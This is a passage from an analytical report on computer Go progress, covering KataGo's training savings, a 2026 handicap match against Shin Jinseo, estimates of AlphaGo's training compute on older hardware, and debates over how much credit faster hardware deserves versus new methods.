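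Companies outside the AI industry could follow the method too. In January 2019 HanDol, a program by the South Korean game publisher NHN Entertainment, beat Shin, then 18. According to Aju News, he was the fifth professional to lose to it, and he doubted that players of his generation could win even if they worked hard.

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street then greatly reduced the computation needed for training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes his program KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 or so that ELF OpenGo used. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took 41 TPU-years and that Leela Zero used at least ten times as much computation as KataGo.

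Wu's main changes to AlphaZero's method were these:

| Change | How it helps | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of varying length | More finished games for the same computation | New |
| Policy target pruning | The search can try unlikely moves without teaching the network to expect them | New |
| Global pooling | Gives the network a summary of the whole board | Image recognition |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Adds a second lesson to each position | Darkforest, 2015 |
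| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Shows which area the network misjudged | Schraudolph's group predicted ownership in 1994 |
| Go-specific inputs | Supply facts that the network would otherwise have to learn | AlphaGo Fan and many others |

The first change was to have KataGo run a long search on a random quarter of its turns and a short one on the rest. The network needs long searches to improve its policy, because the result of a short search hardly differs from the network's existing policy. But it also needs many finished games to improve its value estimates, and searching at length on every turn would leave time for fewer games.

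For most of the run, long searches used up to 1,000 simulations and short ones up to 200. A quarter of moves got long searches, so the average limit was 400 simulations per move, and the same computation produced 2.5 times as many games as giving every move 1,000. KataGo trained only on the positions with long searches, which left it about three eighths fewer training positions than if every move had been given a long search. This was a modest loss because games supply more examples for training the policy than they do results.

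Pruning solves a problem caused by the random noise that AlphaGo Zero added to its priors. Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, but the search still runs simulations on them, and the network then learns to give them higher priors. KataGo makes the search run at least √(2PN) simulations on each move it has tried, where P is the move's prior after the noise and N is the total number of simulations so far. With P = 0.01 and N = 1,000, that is between four and five. If the move turns out badly, the program subtracts the forced simulations before it calculates the search probabilities for training.

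Predicting who will own each point helps in a different way, by locating the network's errors on the board. Suppose a program loses because it evaluated a dead group in one corner as alive. The game's result alone doesn't show which part of the position it misjudged. If the network is also trained on the final owner of each of the 361 points, its largest prediction errors are in that corner, and training corrects them there.

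Wu tested the changes by leaving them out one at a time and found that each made learning more efficient. Moderate savings multiply, so six changes that each cut the computation needed by a third would together cut it about elevenfold. KataGo also saved computation by starting with a small network and moving to the full 20 blocks only after 7.5 days, much as Leela Zero had done.

Wu's fiftyfold saving is relative to ELF OpenGo, so it doesn't show that KataGo could have been trained in 2015. KataGo's run took about 12,300 GPU-hours, a third of the 35,000 that DeepMind reported for training AlphaGo Fan's networks, but it used V100s, which were at least five times as fast as a typical research GPU of 2015. KataGo's 4.2 million games, at up to 400 simulations per move on average, also needed roughly 50 times as many network evaluations as the 30 million games used to train AlphaGo Fan's value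 network. ELF OpenGo's self-play had needed about 1,000 times as many evaluations as those 30 million games.

However, matching AlphaGo Fan would have taken less computation than KataGo used, because KataGo became much stronger and learned without human games. Wu's shorter comparison runs reached about professional strength. Wu also reports that several people used the code to train programs to strong or top amateur level within days on a single GPU.

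### KataGo against Shin Jinseo in 2026

By 2026 the best professionals needed a handicap against KataGo. In July, Shin, by then ranked first in the world, played three games against it in Seoul with two handicap stones. By KataGo's estimate, the stones gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the final game, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

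The time limits favoured him too. Shin had five hours per game followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. It also had to stop calculating during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He won the second by 4.5 points after choosing a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points, again avoiding complicated fights. Many in the Go world had thought a single win would be a success, since KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals who received two handicap stones.

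Three games are too few to establish an exact handicap, but they suggest that KataGo and the best human player are fairly evenly matched when the human gets two stones and the time limits are generous. Between 2012 and 2014, the best programs needed four stones to beat top professionals, so the balance shifted by about six stones in twelve years.

KataGo seems to have done this on modest hardware. The only available description, DoNews' machine-written news brief *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, lists four RTX 3090 cards, a model made for gaming PCs. Together they can do about 140 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. AlphaGo Fan's 176 GPUs could do about 490 trillion if they were similar to K80 processors. The newer cards are faster at less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for playing, so the real difference may be small. Most of the improvement in play since 2015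 must then have come from better networks and longer training.

### Whether anyone could have found these methods sooner

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo show that better methods can replace a great deal of hardware, but they don't show that researchers could have found those methods earlier on slower machines. Whether researchers could have done so depends on the method.

Ownership prediction is the clearest example of an available idea that went unused. It needed no new theory, and Schraudolph's group had used it in 1994. A team could probably also have tried sharing one network between policy and value as soon as it had a deep policy network, in 2014. Neither idea needed more computing power than DeepMind's separate networks did.

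Residual blocks, by contrast, came from image recognition, where researchers had spent several years training deeper and deeper networks on GPUs and had run into the problems that these blocks solve. Go programmers in 2010 had no deep networks, so they had no reason to look for a way to make them deeper.

The training loop falls in between. Its parts were old, and Anthony's group made it work on a small board with a university's resources. But the loop needs a network that can learn what the search finds, and RLGO's sum of small patterns was too crude for that, however good the search. A researcher who tried the loop at the time might well have seen little improvement and given up.

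Faster hardware also makes methods easier to find. Wu had to train new networks each time he compared changes to KataGo, and DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings with the help of a network from a preliminary run. On slower machines, researchers try fewer ideas and are more likely to abandon a good one after a failure. After 2017, a team whose first attempt at the loop failed could look for a mistake in its code, whereas an earlier team would not have known whether the idea was wrong or its computer was too slow.

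AlphaGo's value network is the most plausible place where time could have been saved. In 2014 a team could have trained a shared policy and value network on human games, as DeepMind did in 2017, and added ownership prediction. That might have brought the win over Fan Hui forward by some months. The plan would still have needed a deep policy network, so it is unlikely to have worked before about 2012.

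## Could AlphaGo have been trained in 2006, 2010 or 2012?

DeepMind has never published the total number of operations used to train AlphaGo, but its articles describe the networks, training batches and self-play games in enough detail to estimate it. The number of machines the same training would have needed in earlier years can then be calculated from the speeds of older chips. The totals and costs below are this report's own estimates, and any of them could be off by a factor of two or three.

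### Counting AlphaGo Fan's operations

AlphaGo Fan's policy network takes 48 input planes and has 192 filters per layer. Its first layer has 5 × 5 × 48 × 192 = 230,400 weights. Each of the next eleven has 3 × 3 × 192 × 192 = 331,776, and the last has 192, for a total of 3.9 million. The network applies every weight at each of the board's 361 points. One evaluation therefore takes 1.4 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 2.8 billion operations.

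Training on a position takes more arithmetic than evaluating it, because the computer must also work out how to correct each weight. The corrections take twice as much arithmetic as the evaluation, according to a rule of thumb in *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI systems. Evaluation and correction together then take 3 × 2.8 = 8.4 billion operations per position. The value network is almost the same size, so the same figures apply to it.

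Silver and colleagues give the number and size of the batches. The two rows with games assume 250 moves per game:

| Stage | Amount of work | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, from human games | 340 million batches of 16 positions | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Policy network, improved by self-play | 1.28 million games | 0.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Games for the value network | 30 million games | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Value network | 50 million batches of 32 positions | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
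| Total | | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

In the first row, for example, 340 million batches of 16 make 5.4 billion training positions (each position from the human games was used many times). Multiplying 5.4 billion by 8.4 billion gives 4.6 × 10¹⁹.

The reported training times provide a check on the operation counts. Fifty GPUs running for three weeks supply 91 million GPU-seconds, so the count for the first stage implies that each GPU performed 0.50 trillion operations per second. The counts for the self-play stage and the value network imply 0.52 trillion and 0.44 trillion. During play, a GPU evaluated the policy network in 4.8 milliseconds, or 0.58 trillion operations per second. These rates are similar, so the count for any one stage is unlikely to be badly wrong.

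DeepMind did not name its GPUs. If they were similar to the processors on Nvidia's K80 card, each of which can do 2.8 trillion operations a second, they ran at 16% to 21% of their peak speed. That is believable, because it falls between the 10% Epoch AI often assumed for the systems in its *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) and the 30% to 50% it gives as typical of large training runs.

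The true total is probably somewhat higher than 8.2 × 10¹⁹. Silver and colleagues mention a second pass through the training, in which the first value network helped to improve the policy by self-play. Repeating the last three stages would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁰. Some self-play games must also have been wasted because they ended before the randomly chosen move at which the program was to take a position. This report uses a round figure of 10²⁰ from here on.

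### AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used a network with 22 million weights, so evaluating one position takes 16 billion operations. At 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, the run's 4.9 million games need 1.6 trillion evaluations, or 2.5 × 10²² operations. Test matches between successive networks add about 6%, bringing the total to 2.7 × 10²² operations, 270 times the total for AlphaGo Fan.

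Almost all of this computation went into playing the games. Adjusting the network's weights on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions took 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, fewer than AlphaGo Fan's whole training took.

The 40-day run used a network twice as deep and played 29 million games. If it also used 1,600 simulations per move, it took about 3 × 10²³ operations. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) uses a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so that figure equals 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about half the total above. AlphaGo Fan took little more than one petaflop/s-day.

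The computation used to train AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master is harder to estimate, because DeepMind did not say how many games they learned from. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that Master and Zero were the first AI systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any earlier system. AlphaGo Lee, which came before both, was therefore trained with less than a tenth as many operations as Master.

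KataGo's training computation is better estimated from its hardware than from its games, because the program changed its network size during training. It used about 12,300 GPU-hours on V100s, which can do 125 trillion operations a second at low precision. If the GPUs ran at 18% of that speed, the total is 10²¹ operations, ten times AlphaGo Fan's. This estimate is less certain, because 10% would give half as much and 30% would give 1.7 times as much.

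On these figures, KataGo needed about 1/27 of the computation used in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt a Go program in 2026, gives a similar figure in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026). He credits KataGo with a fortyfold cut in the computation needed to train a very strong program without human games.

### What older machines could do

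Graphics cards for gaming PCs offered the cheapest arithmetic in all three years. These are Nvidia's peak speeds and launch prices for the best-known fast cards:

| Card | On sale | Operations per second | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | November 2006 | 0.35 trillion | $599 |
| GeForce GTX 580 | November 2010 | 1.58 trillion | $499 |
| GeForce GTX 680 | March 2012 | 3.09 trillion | $499 |

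The price of a given speed fell about tenfold in a little over five years. This is between the two rates Carey cites for computing in general, which are a tenfold fall every four years over the long run and one every 10 to 16 years more recently.

No program reaches a card's peak speed, so the next table uses 20% of peak, roughly what AlphaGo's GPUs seem to have reached. Skilled programmers could do better even on old cards. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in five or six days on two GTX 580 cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimates that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet. Dividing Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero by 300,000 gives 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, which works out at about 36% of the two cards' peak speed.

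At 20%, an 8800 GTX does 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations in three months, so it could have trained AlexNet in that time. AlphaGo Fan needed about 190 times as much. The table gives the number of cards needed to finish each program's training in three months. The cost is twice the price of the cards, to allow for the computers around them:

| Program | 2006 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 190 cards, $220,000 | 41 cards, $41,000 | 21 cards, $21,000 |
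| KataGo | 1,900 cards, $2.2 million | 410 cards, $410,000 | 210 cards, $210,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 50,000 cards, $60 million | 11,000 cards, $11 million | 5,600 cards, $5.6 million |

A team willing to wait six months would have needed half as many cards. A university department could therefore have afforded to train AlphaGo Fan in 2012. In 2010 the training would have required a large grant, and even in 2006 a large company could have paid for it without much trouble. But before 2012, AlphaGo Zero's method would have cost more than anyone was likely to spend on a board game.

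Researchers at the time used far less computation than they could have afforded. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the computation used in the final training runs of 123 notable systems, and its trend line is at about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations in 2010. One 8800 GTX, a graphics card that was then four years old, could have done over 700 times as many in three months. Few people then expected large networks to be worth such an effort.

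AlphaGo Fan still used an unusually large amount of computation for its date. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that ordinary systems used about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations at the start of 2016, a thirtieth of AlphaGo Fan's total. They see AlphaGo as the start of a separate group of very large projects, which they attribute to a sharp rise in companies' spending. The computation used by ordinary systems doubled about every six months, so it would have reached AlphaGo Fan's total of about 10²⁰ operations around the middle of 2018. This trend covers many fields and is only a loose guide to Go, but the date falls at the late end of the range already estimated for a smaller team working without DeepMind's example.

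### Experiments, software and play

These totals cover only the final training run, but a team also needs computation for the networks it trains along the way. In DeepMind's article, Silver and colleagues report results for the match network, for policy networks with 128, 256 and 384 filters per layer, and for three more with fewer input planes. The 384-filter network needs almost four times as much computation as the match network. If DeepMind trained all six of the other networks for equally long, together they took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, four times as many as AlphaGo Fan's entire final training.

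The first value network, which memorised its games, and any experiments that DeepMind did not publish add to that. The whole project may well have taken 10²¹ operations, ten times as many as the final run. Experiments seem to have taken a smaller share of AlphaGo Zero's budget. Carey guesses that its final run cost Google about $3 million and the whole project between $3 million and $10 million. But AlphaGo Zero's designers already knew most of what had worked in AlphaGo.

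The software obstacle is harder to quantify. Sevilla and colleagues recount that by 2005 researchers had explained how GPUs could train large models, and by 2006 they were training convolutional networks on them. In 2009 another group used GPUs to train a network with 100 million weights, 25 times as many as AlphaGo's policy network. GPU training was therefore possible in 2006, 2010 and 2012, but each group had to write much of its own code, and Nvidia didn't release its general programming tools until 2007.

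Training one network on many cards at once would also have been difficult. An 8800 GTX would have needed about two seconds to process a batch of 16 positions, and would then have sent 3.9 million corrections, about 16 megabytes, to the machine that held the shared weights. An ordinary gigabit office network could carry that in an eighth of a second. But 190 cards would have sent 1.5 gigabytes a second, twelve times what one such connection could carry, so the team would have had to divide the weights among a dozen machines and keep them synchronized. DeepMind distributed its training with DistBelief, software that Google's engineers first described in 2012. The self-play games, a quarter of the computation, would have been easy to divide among the cards, because each card can play its games independently.

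Playing the match would have required less hardware than training. The version of AlphaGo with eight GPUs was rated only 18 points below Fan Hui. If those GPUs were similar to K80 processors, 65 cards from 2006, 14 from 2010 or 7 from 2012 could have matched their peak speed. A team could have reused a third of its training cards, though it would also have needed several dozen ordinary processors for the rollouts. Communication between machines would have slowed the search somewhat.

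### Human games in place of computation

AlphaGo Fan took much less computation to train than AlphaGo Zero, mainly because it learned from games people had already played. From a strong player's move, the network could learn which of some 250 moves was good without any computation to find it. AlphaGo Zero had to run 1,600 evaluations to get the same kind of guidance, which was poor in the first hours of training.

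DeepMind's 2017 comparison of AlphaGo Zero with an identical network trained on human games gives a rough estimate of how much computation the human games saved. DeepMind scheduled 800,000 batches for the human-trained network. If those batches were the same size as AlphaGo Zero's, training that network took 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first third of the three-day run, after at most 9 × 10²¹ operations. Human games therefore cut the computation needed to reach that level by a factor of up to about 100, but they would not have helped a network go far beyond it.

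A team in any of the three years would have had enough game records, since Stern's group already had more games in 2006 than DeepMind later used. Those games were also of higher quality because they came from professionals. DeepMind's came from strong amateurs, and 35% of them were handicap games, which start from an uneven position. Game records accumulate, so the supply was at least as good in 2010 and 2012.

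### What a team would have faced in each year

Suppose a team had 18 months, a little less than DeepMind took from early 2014 to the win over Fan Hui, and needed 10²¹ operations for all its experiments and the final run. At 20% of peak speed, it would have needed about 310 graphics cards in 2006, 68 in 2010 or 35 in 2012. Including the computers to run them, the cards would have cost $370,000, $68,000 and $35,000. Electricity might have added about $100,000 to the 2006 total. DeepMind's core team put in perhaps 14 person-years over two years, which at $100,000 each comes to $1.4 million, more than the machines would have cost in any of the three years.

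The figure for 2006 is the least realistic. A team that could not program the new graphics cards would have had to use ordinary processors. A good one, Intel's Core 2 Duo E6600, cost $316 and had a peak speed of 38 billion operations a second, a ninth of the 8800 GTX's. The project would have needed about 2,800 such computers for 18 months, at a cost of over $2 million. Google or IBM had that many machines, but neither would have had evidence to justify the spending, because Monte Carlo tree search was only months old and barely worked on the full-size board, and nobody had yet trained even a small convolutional network to predict professional moves.

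By the end of 2010, tree search was working well, and the obstacle was that there was no evidence a large network would play good Go. Getting that evidence would have been cheap. Clark and Storkey's 2014 network took four days to train on a GTX 780, which has 2.5 times the peak speed of the older GTX 580, so the same training would have taken about ten days on a GTX 580. A researcher would have needed several attempts to find a good design, so the work might have taken a few months on one $500 card. Training the network to also judge positions would have required more cards and a solution to the memorising problem, but a team with that first result could have made a case for pursuing both.

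In 2012 a university group could have afforded all the hardware for the project, and after the ImageNet contest that autumn it also had a reason to try. It would still have had to write its own software, discover why a value network trained on whole games fails, and find funding to pay several people for a year or two. Faster chips would have shortened its experiments.

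## 2016 to 2026: rival explanations and attempts to measure the share of hardware

A university group could have paid for AlphaGo's computation in 2012, so the price of hardware doesn't explain the last three years of the wait. Over longer periods, though, Go programs improved as computers became faster. Since the match against Lee Sedol, people have disagreed about how much they should credit faster hardware, new ideas, and DeepMind's decision to put a strong team on a game that few others were working on.

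### A regression on 104 results

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, made the most direct attempt to measure hardware's contribution. They collected results of Go programs against humans and worked out each program's strength from its opponent's grade and the handicap. For 104 results since 1990, they also knew roughly how fast the program's computer was. They then fitted a straight line:

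Elo = 1,501 + 246 × log₁₀(computing power),

with computing power in billions of operations per second. On average, a program on a computer ten times as fast was 246 points stronger. Computing power explained 49% of the variation in Go ratings. In chess, where the gain was almost the same at 242 points, it explained 88%.

The 49% figure measures how closely the ratings follow the line, not hardware's share of the credit. Suppose computing power had no effect, and better methods alone made programs 84 points stronger each year, the average rate that Thompson and colleagues report. Computers became about 95% faster each year over the same period, or tenfold every three and a half years. A regression would then show a gain of about 290 points for each tenfold increase in computing power and explain 100% of the variation, even though hardware had contributed nothing. The slope they found is close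 to this.

The figure could also be too low. One game against a human is a poor measure of a program's strength, and the resulting errors scatter the ratings around the line even if hardware is very important. The percentage also depends on the formula. When Thompson and colleagues replaced the rating with its logarithm, the explained share in Go rose from 49% to 63%. The comparison with chess is also imperfect, because they measured chess computers by positions searched per second, which depends on the software as well as the machine.

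Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation mainly by citing experiments in which programs perform better when given more computing power. They also argue that nobody would have kept paying for larger machines if they brought no benefit. Both arguments show that hardware helped, but not that it accounts for half of the progress.

Thompson and colleagues also ran a stricter test, comparing changes from one result to the next, which removes a steady upward trend that two series happen to share. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was still associated with a gain of 209 points, but it explained only 24% of the variation. This is better evidence, but it can't separate the effect of a new machine from that of a new method introduced at the same time. They also found that spending on Go hardware peaked twice, when MoGo moved to a supercomputer in 2008 and when AlphaGo played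 Lee in 2016. Both times the programmers had a new method that could make use of many processors.

In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit half or more of all improvement to computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". The qualification in brackets matters a great deal in Go, where faster processors did little for the leading programs between about 2000 and 2006, until Monte Carlo tree search allowed programs to benefit from the extra speed.

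### What faster machines did for an unchanged program

Experiments that change only the hardware give a better estimate of its direct effect. In these, each doubling of the hardware added about 100 rating points to MCTS programs in the middle of their range, and 56 to 60 to MoGo and AlphaGo near the top of theirs. These figures come from games between programs, on scales where one amateur grade is worth about 230 points, compared with 100 on the European Go Federation scale that Thompson and colleagues used.

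Their 84 points a year is 0.84 of a grade. Computing power grew by 95% a year, almost one doubling, which would have added between 0.23 and 0.42 of a grade a year to an unchanged program. So hardware alone accounts for between about 28% and 50% of the average yearly progress. Grace's 2013 estimate of about half is at the top of this range. It had seemed high on the assumption that computing power doubled every two years, but Go programmers increased theirs about twice as fast.

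The range is an average over almost three decades, and the hardware figures are questionable. For AlphaGo, Thompson and colleagues added up 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs, although the TPUs had replaced the GPUs by the match in Seoul. They also give two figures for the total growth in computing power since 1990, 390 million-fold and a hundred billion-fold, and only the first fits growth of 95% a year.

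### AlphaGo and Crazy Stone on the same line

In DeepMind's tests, the version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs was 1,211 points stronger than Crazy Stone. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds 246 points, closing that gap would take roughly 80,000 times as much computing power (10^(1,211/246)).

AlphaGo's hardware advantage over Crazy Stone was much smaller than that. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs. At 50 billion operations per second each, a rough figure for 2015, they could do 1.6 trillion operations per second. AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs could do about 60 trillion at the same rate, and its GPUs another 490 trillion if they were similar to K80 processors. That makes AlphaGo's hardware about 340 times as fast. At 246 points per tenfold increase in speed, hardware accounts for 620 of the 1,211 points and leaves 590 for better methods.

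But this calculation mixes two rating scales. On the European scale, 246 points are about two and a half amateur grades, which are worth some 570 points on DeepMind's scale. With that conversion, the gap between the two programs requires only about 140 times the computing power. AlphaGo had more than that, so hardware seems to explain the whole gap. Neither calculation is clearly right, because Thompson and colleagues also quote a rating of 5,135 for AlphaGo Zero, which can't come from the European scale. If their regression included ratings like that, the slope of 246 already mixes scales.

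Even the second calculation wouldn't show that faster hardware could have made Crazy Stone as strong as AlphaGo. AlphaGo's GPUs would not have helped Crazy Stone, which ran its rollouts on CPUs and had no deep networks to run on GPUs. AlphaGo also had about 38 times as many CPUs, or a little over five doublings. At MoGo's 60 points per doubling, the extra CPUs would have added roughly 315 points to Crazy Stone's rating, about a quarter of the gap.

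### Standard parts on a large scale

Some observers have found little new in AlphaGo's design. Scientific American's 2016 essay credited known methods and good engineering. It also gave hardware a small role during games, because spreading AlphaGo over many machines improved it only marginally, and emphasised the program's ability to keep improving by playing itself.

Whether the extra machines helped "marginally" depends on the measure. They added only a small part of AlphaGo's lead over other programs, but they roughly doubled its estimated chance of beating Fan Hui over five games. Self-play was also less central in 2015 than the essay suggests, because the policy network that guided the search had learned from human games.

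Dean gives scale a larger role. She writes that the only technical problem with Go was the size of its game tree, and that DeepMind combined existing methods at very large scale. She identifies one new idea, plugging learned networks into the tree search. Gelly and Silver had already done this with a simple value function in 2007, so only the use of deep networks was new. Deep networks gained more than 1,400 points, compared with 65 for the simple function.

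The view that AlphaGo consisted of standard parts is largely correct, but it explains the date only if one considers when those parts became standard. The rule for improving a policy through self-play dates from 1992 and MCTS from 2006. Dean calls convolutional networks "the tool of the moment" because of their success in image recognition, which came in 2012. AlphaGo's parts therefore point to a date after 2012, even though none of them was new in 2015.

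### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) makes a more general case for hardware. He argues that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but eventually stops producing gains. As computing gets cheaper, methods that can use ever more computation overtake those programs. Sutton thinks the most important of these methods are search and learning. In his account, Go followed the pattern of chess about 20 years later. He says that efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge proved irrelevant or harmful once researchers could search effectively on a large scale. Self-play also allowed programs to learn a value function.

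Much of the history of computer Go fits this explanation. MCTS programs with little built-in knowledge overtook programs that relied on hand-written Go knowledge on the small 9×9 board, and AlphaGo Zero beat every earlier version of AlphaGo without learning from human games.

The first win over a professional fits Sutton's argument less well. AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui, relied on human games and hand-made inputs. AlphaGo Zero did without this help, but it came two years later and its three-day run needed about 270 times as much training computation. Human knowledge therefore probably brought the first win forward. Sutton allows for short-term effects like this when he says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

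He also says little about how long it takes for hardware to become powerful enough for a given method. He writes that general methods won once researchers had far more computing power "and a means was found to put it to good use". Bouzy and Helmstetter had about a thousand times Brügmann's computing power in 2003, but their programs stayed weak because they lacked a good way to search a tree. Between 2012 and 2015 the computation was also affordable, but Go programmers were still looking for a way to use it.

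A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to the design of the network and its training. One of his examples is the convolutional network, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in an image. Brooks expects that a network without this design would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn that fact.

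Brooks doesn't discuss Go, but the history of computer Go supports him on this point. Schraudolph's group cut the number of training games about 220-fold in 1994 by building the geometry of the board into its network. DeepMind's decision to train its value network on one position per game was also a human insight, although it contained no knowledge of Go. Sutton could fairly reply that both changes helped the programs learn without specifying which moves to play, but people still had to think of them, and the time this took helped delay AlphaGo.

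### A new insight or a neglected game

A related dispute concerns how suddenly AI can improve. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who has long argued that advanced AI might escape human control, cited AlphaGo as evidence that a better and simpler design can produce very fast gains. He pointed out that in two years Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them, and that AlphaGo Zero had become stronger than earlier versions without using centuries of human Go knowledge. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against AlphaGo's progress.

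DeepMind's tests support him on AlphaGo Zero, since the new network design added about 1,200 Elo points when trained on the same games. But residual networks appeared only after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, so they can't explain that win.

Yudkowsky also considered why nobody else could immediately build AlphaGo Zero. He thought that either Google had chips (TPUs) that others could not buy, or DeepMind had unusual expertise in using existing ideas, or both. Facebook and the volunteers of Leela Zero soon built similar programs without TPUs, and the expertise spread quickly once DeepMind published its method. Before publication, however, expertise could have given DeepMind a real lead.

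The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about what AlphaGo shows. In a reply on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that small teams working in secret sometimes make large improvements to a single product. He considered such jumps rare but not abnormal, and added that a Go program has a much narrower range of abilities than a firm or an economy. He saw no clear sign that AlphaGo was an outlier among software products. His argument is compatible with a large jump in Go, because he was concerned with whether a small team could suddenly build a much broader AI.

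A reader of that post compared AlphaGo with programs for Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The Arimaa program that beat the best human players had gained about 400 Elo points in its last year. About two changes contributed 80 points each, a few contributed 25 to 35, and many small ones made up the rest. AlphaGo's progress came in larger jumps, since its value network alone added 474 points to the complete program. Arimaa also had few researchers, so a small field does not by itself make progress come in large jumps.

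Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks computer Go could improve rapidly because people had neglected it. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". On this view, jumps are common in small fields, where one good team can do more than everyone before it. As a field grows, more people look for improvements, and progress becomes smoother.

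Chess gives this view some support. Many more people had worked on chess programs, and in Thompson and colleagues' data chess ratings lie closer to the fitted line, with a typical error of 180 points compared with 396 in Go. Some of that difference must come from better records, since chess programs play far more rated games. Neglect would also help explain why Go programmers were slow to return to ownership prediction after 1994.

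Christiano's explanation works less well for the years before 2012. More people working on Go would have found improvements to MCTS, but they would have had little reason to train a large network, and Japanese government funding in the 1980s had not produced a strong program. The explanation works better for 2012 to 2015, when advances in image recognition were public but only a few people were applying the same methods to Go. In those years the new effort and the new insight are hard to tell apart, because DeepMind's team made it possible to find out why the first value network had failed.

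### Methods that need large machines

All attempts to divide the credit assume that hardware and methods make separate contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method scores 1,900 on a slow machine and 2,000 on a fast one, while a new method scores 1,700 and 2,900. Moving from the old method on the slow machine to the new one on the fast machine gains 1,000 points, and there are two ways to divide that gain, neither more correct than the other. If the machine changes first, hardware gets credit for 100 points and the method for 900. If the method changes first, the score falls by 200 points and hardware then adds 1,200.

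Recent research on language models suggests that this is a practical problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. By including such effects, they could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold.

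Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis for Go, and the analysis covers training efficiency, while many of the Go experiments varied the hardware used in play. But AlphaGo's results show a similar pattern. AlphaGo was 252 points stronger than Crazy Stone with one GPU and 961 points stronger with eight. Small policy networks also played badly, so a programmer with a slow machine in 2008 could have tried the right kind of network and reasonably concluded that it was no good.

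Other methods helped on machines of any size. Schraudolph's group got its large saving with a network of fewer than 500 weights, and MoGo's RAVE estimates gained 275 points with only 3,000 rollouts per move. So the finding about language models applies best to deep networks in Go, and much less to earlier improvements. The finding makes hardware more important than a count of ideas would suggest, but only up to the point where a large enough network became practical.

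### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

In March 2026, Hassabis still described AlphaGo's success as coming a decade before many experts had thought possible. This description judges AlphaGo's timing against forecasts, which can be too early or too late. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from recent progress and expected programs to pass the best humans in about four years, slightly earlier than they did.

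A comparison with past results is more informative. Programs first beat a 9-dan professional with four handicap stones in March 2012, and they still needed four in March 2014. The table extends both results at Grace's rate of one stone a year. AlphaGo's position comes from the professionals' estimate of its chances against Lee, at 230 points per stone:

| Date | Trend, relative to top professionals | AlphaGo |
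|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 0.4 to 2.4 stones behind | 1.7 to 2.2 stones behind |
| March 2016 | level to 2 stones behind | 0.4 to 0.9 stones ahead |

By this measure AlphaGo Fan was roughly on trend, and AlphaGo Lee was between half a stone and three stones above it. Without its extra machines, AlphaGo Fan would have been about one stone weaker and below the trend. The faster chips in Seoul added about 0.6 of a stone, so they explain only part of AlphaGo Lee's lead. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AI took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, so a lead of one or two years is also small by comparison.

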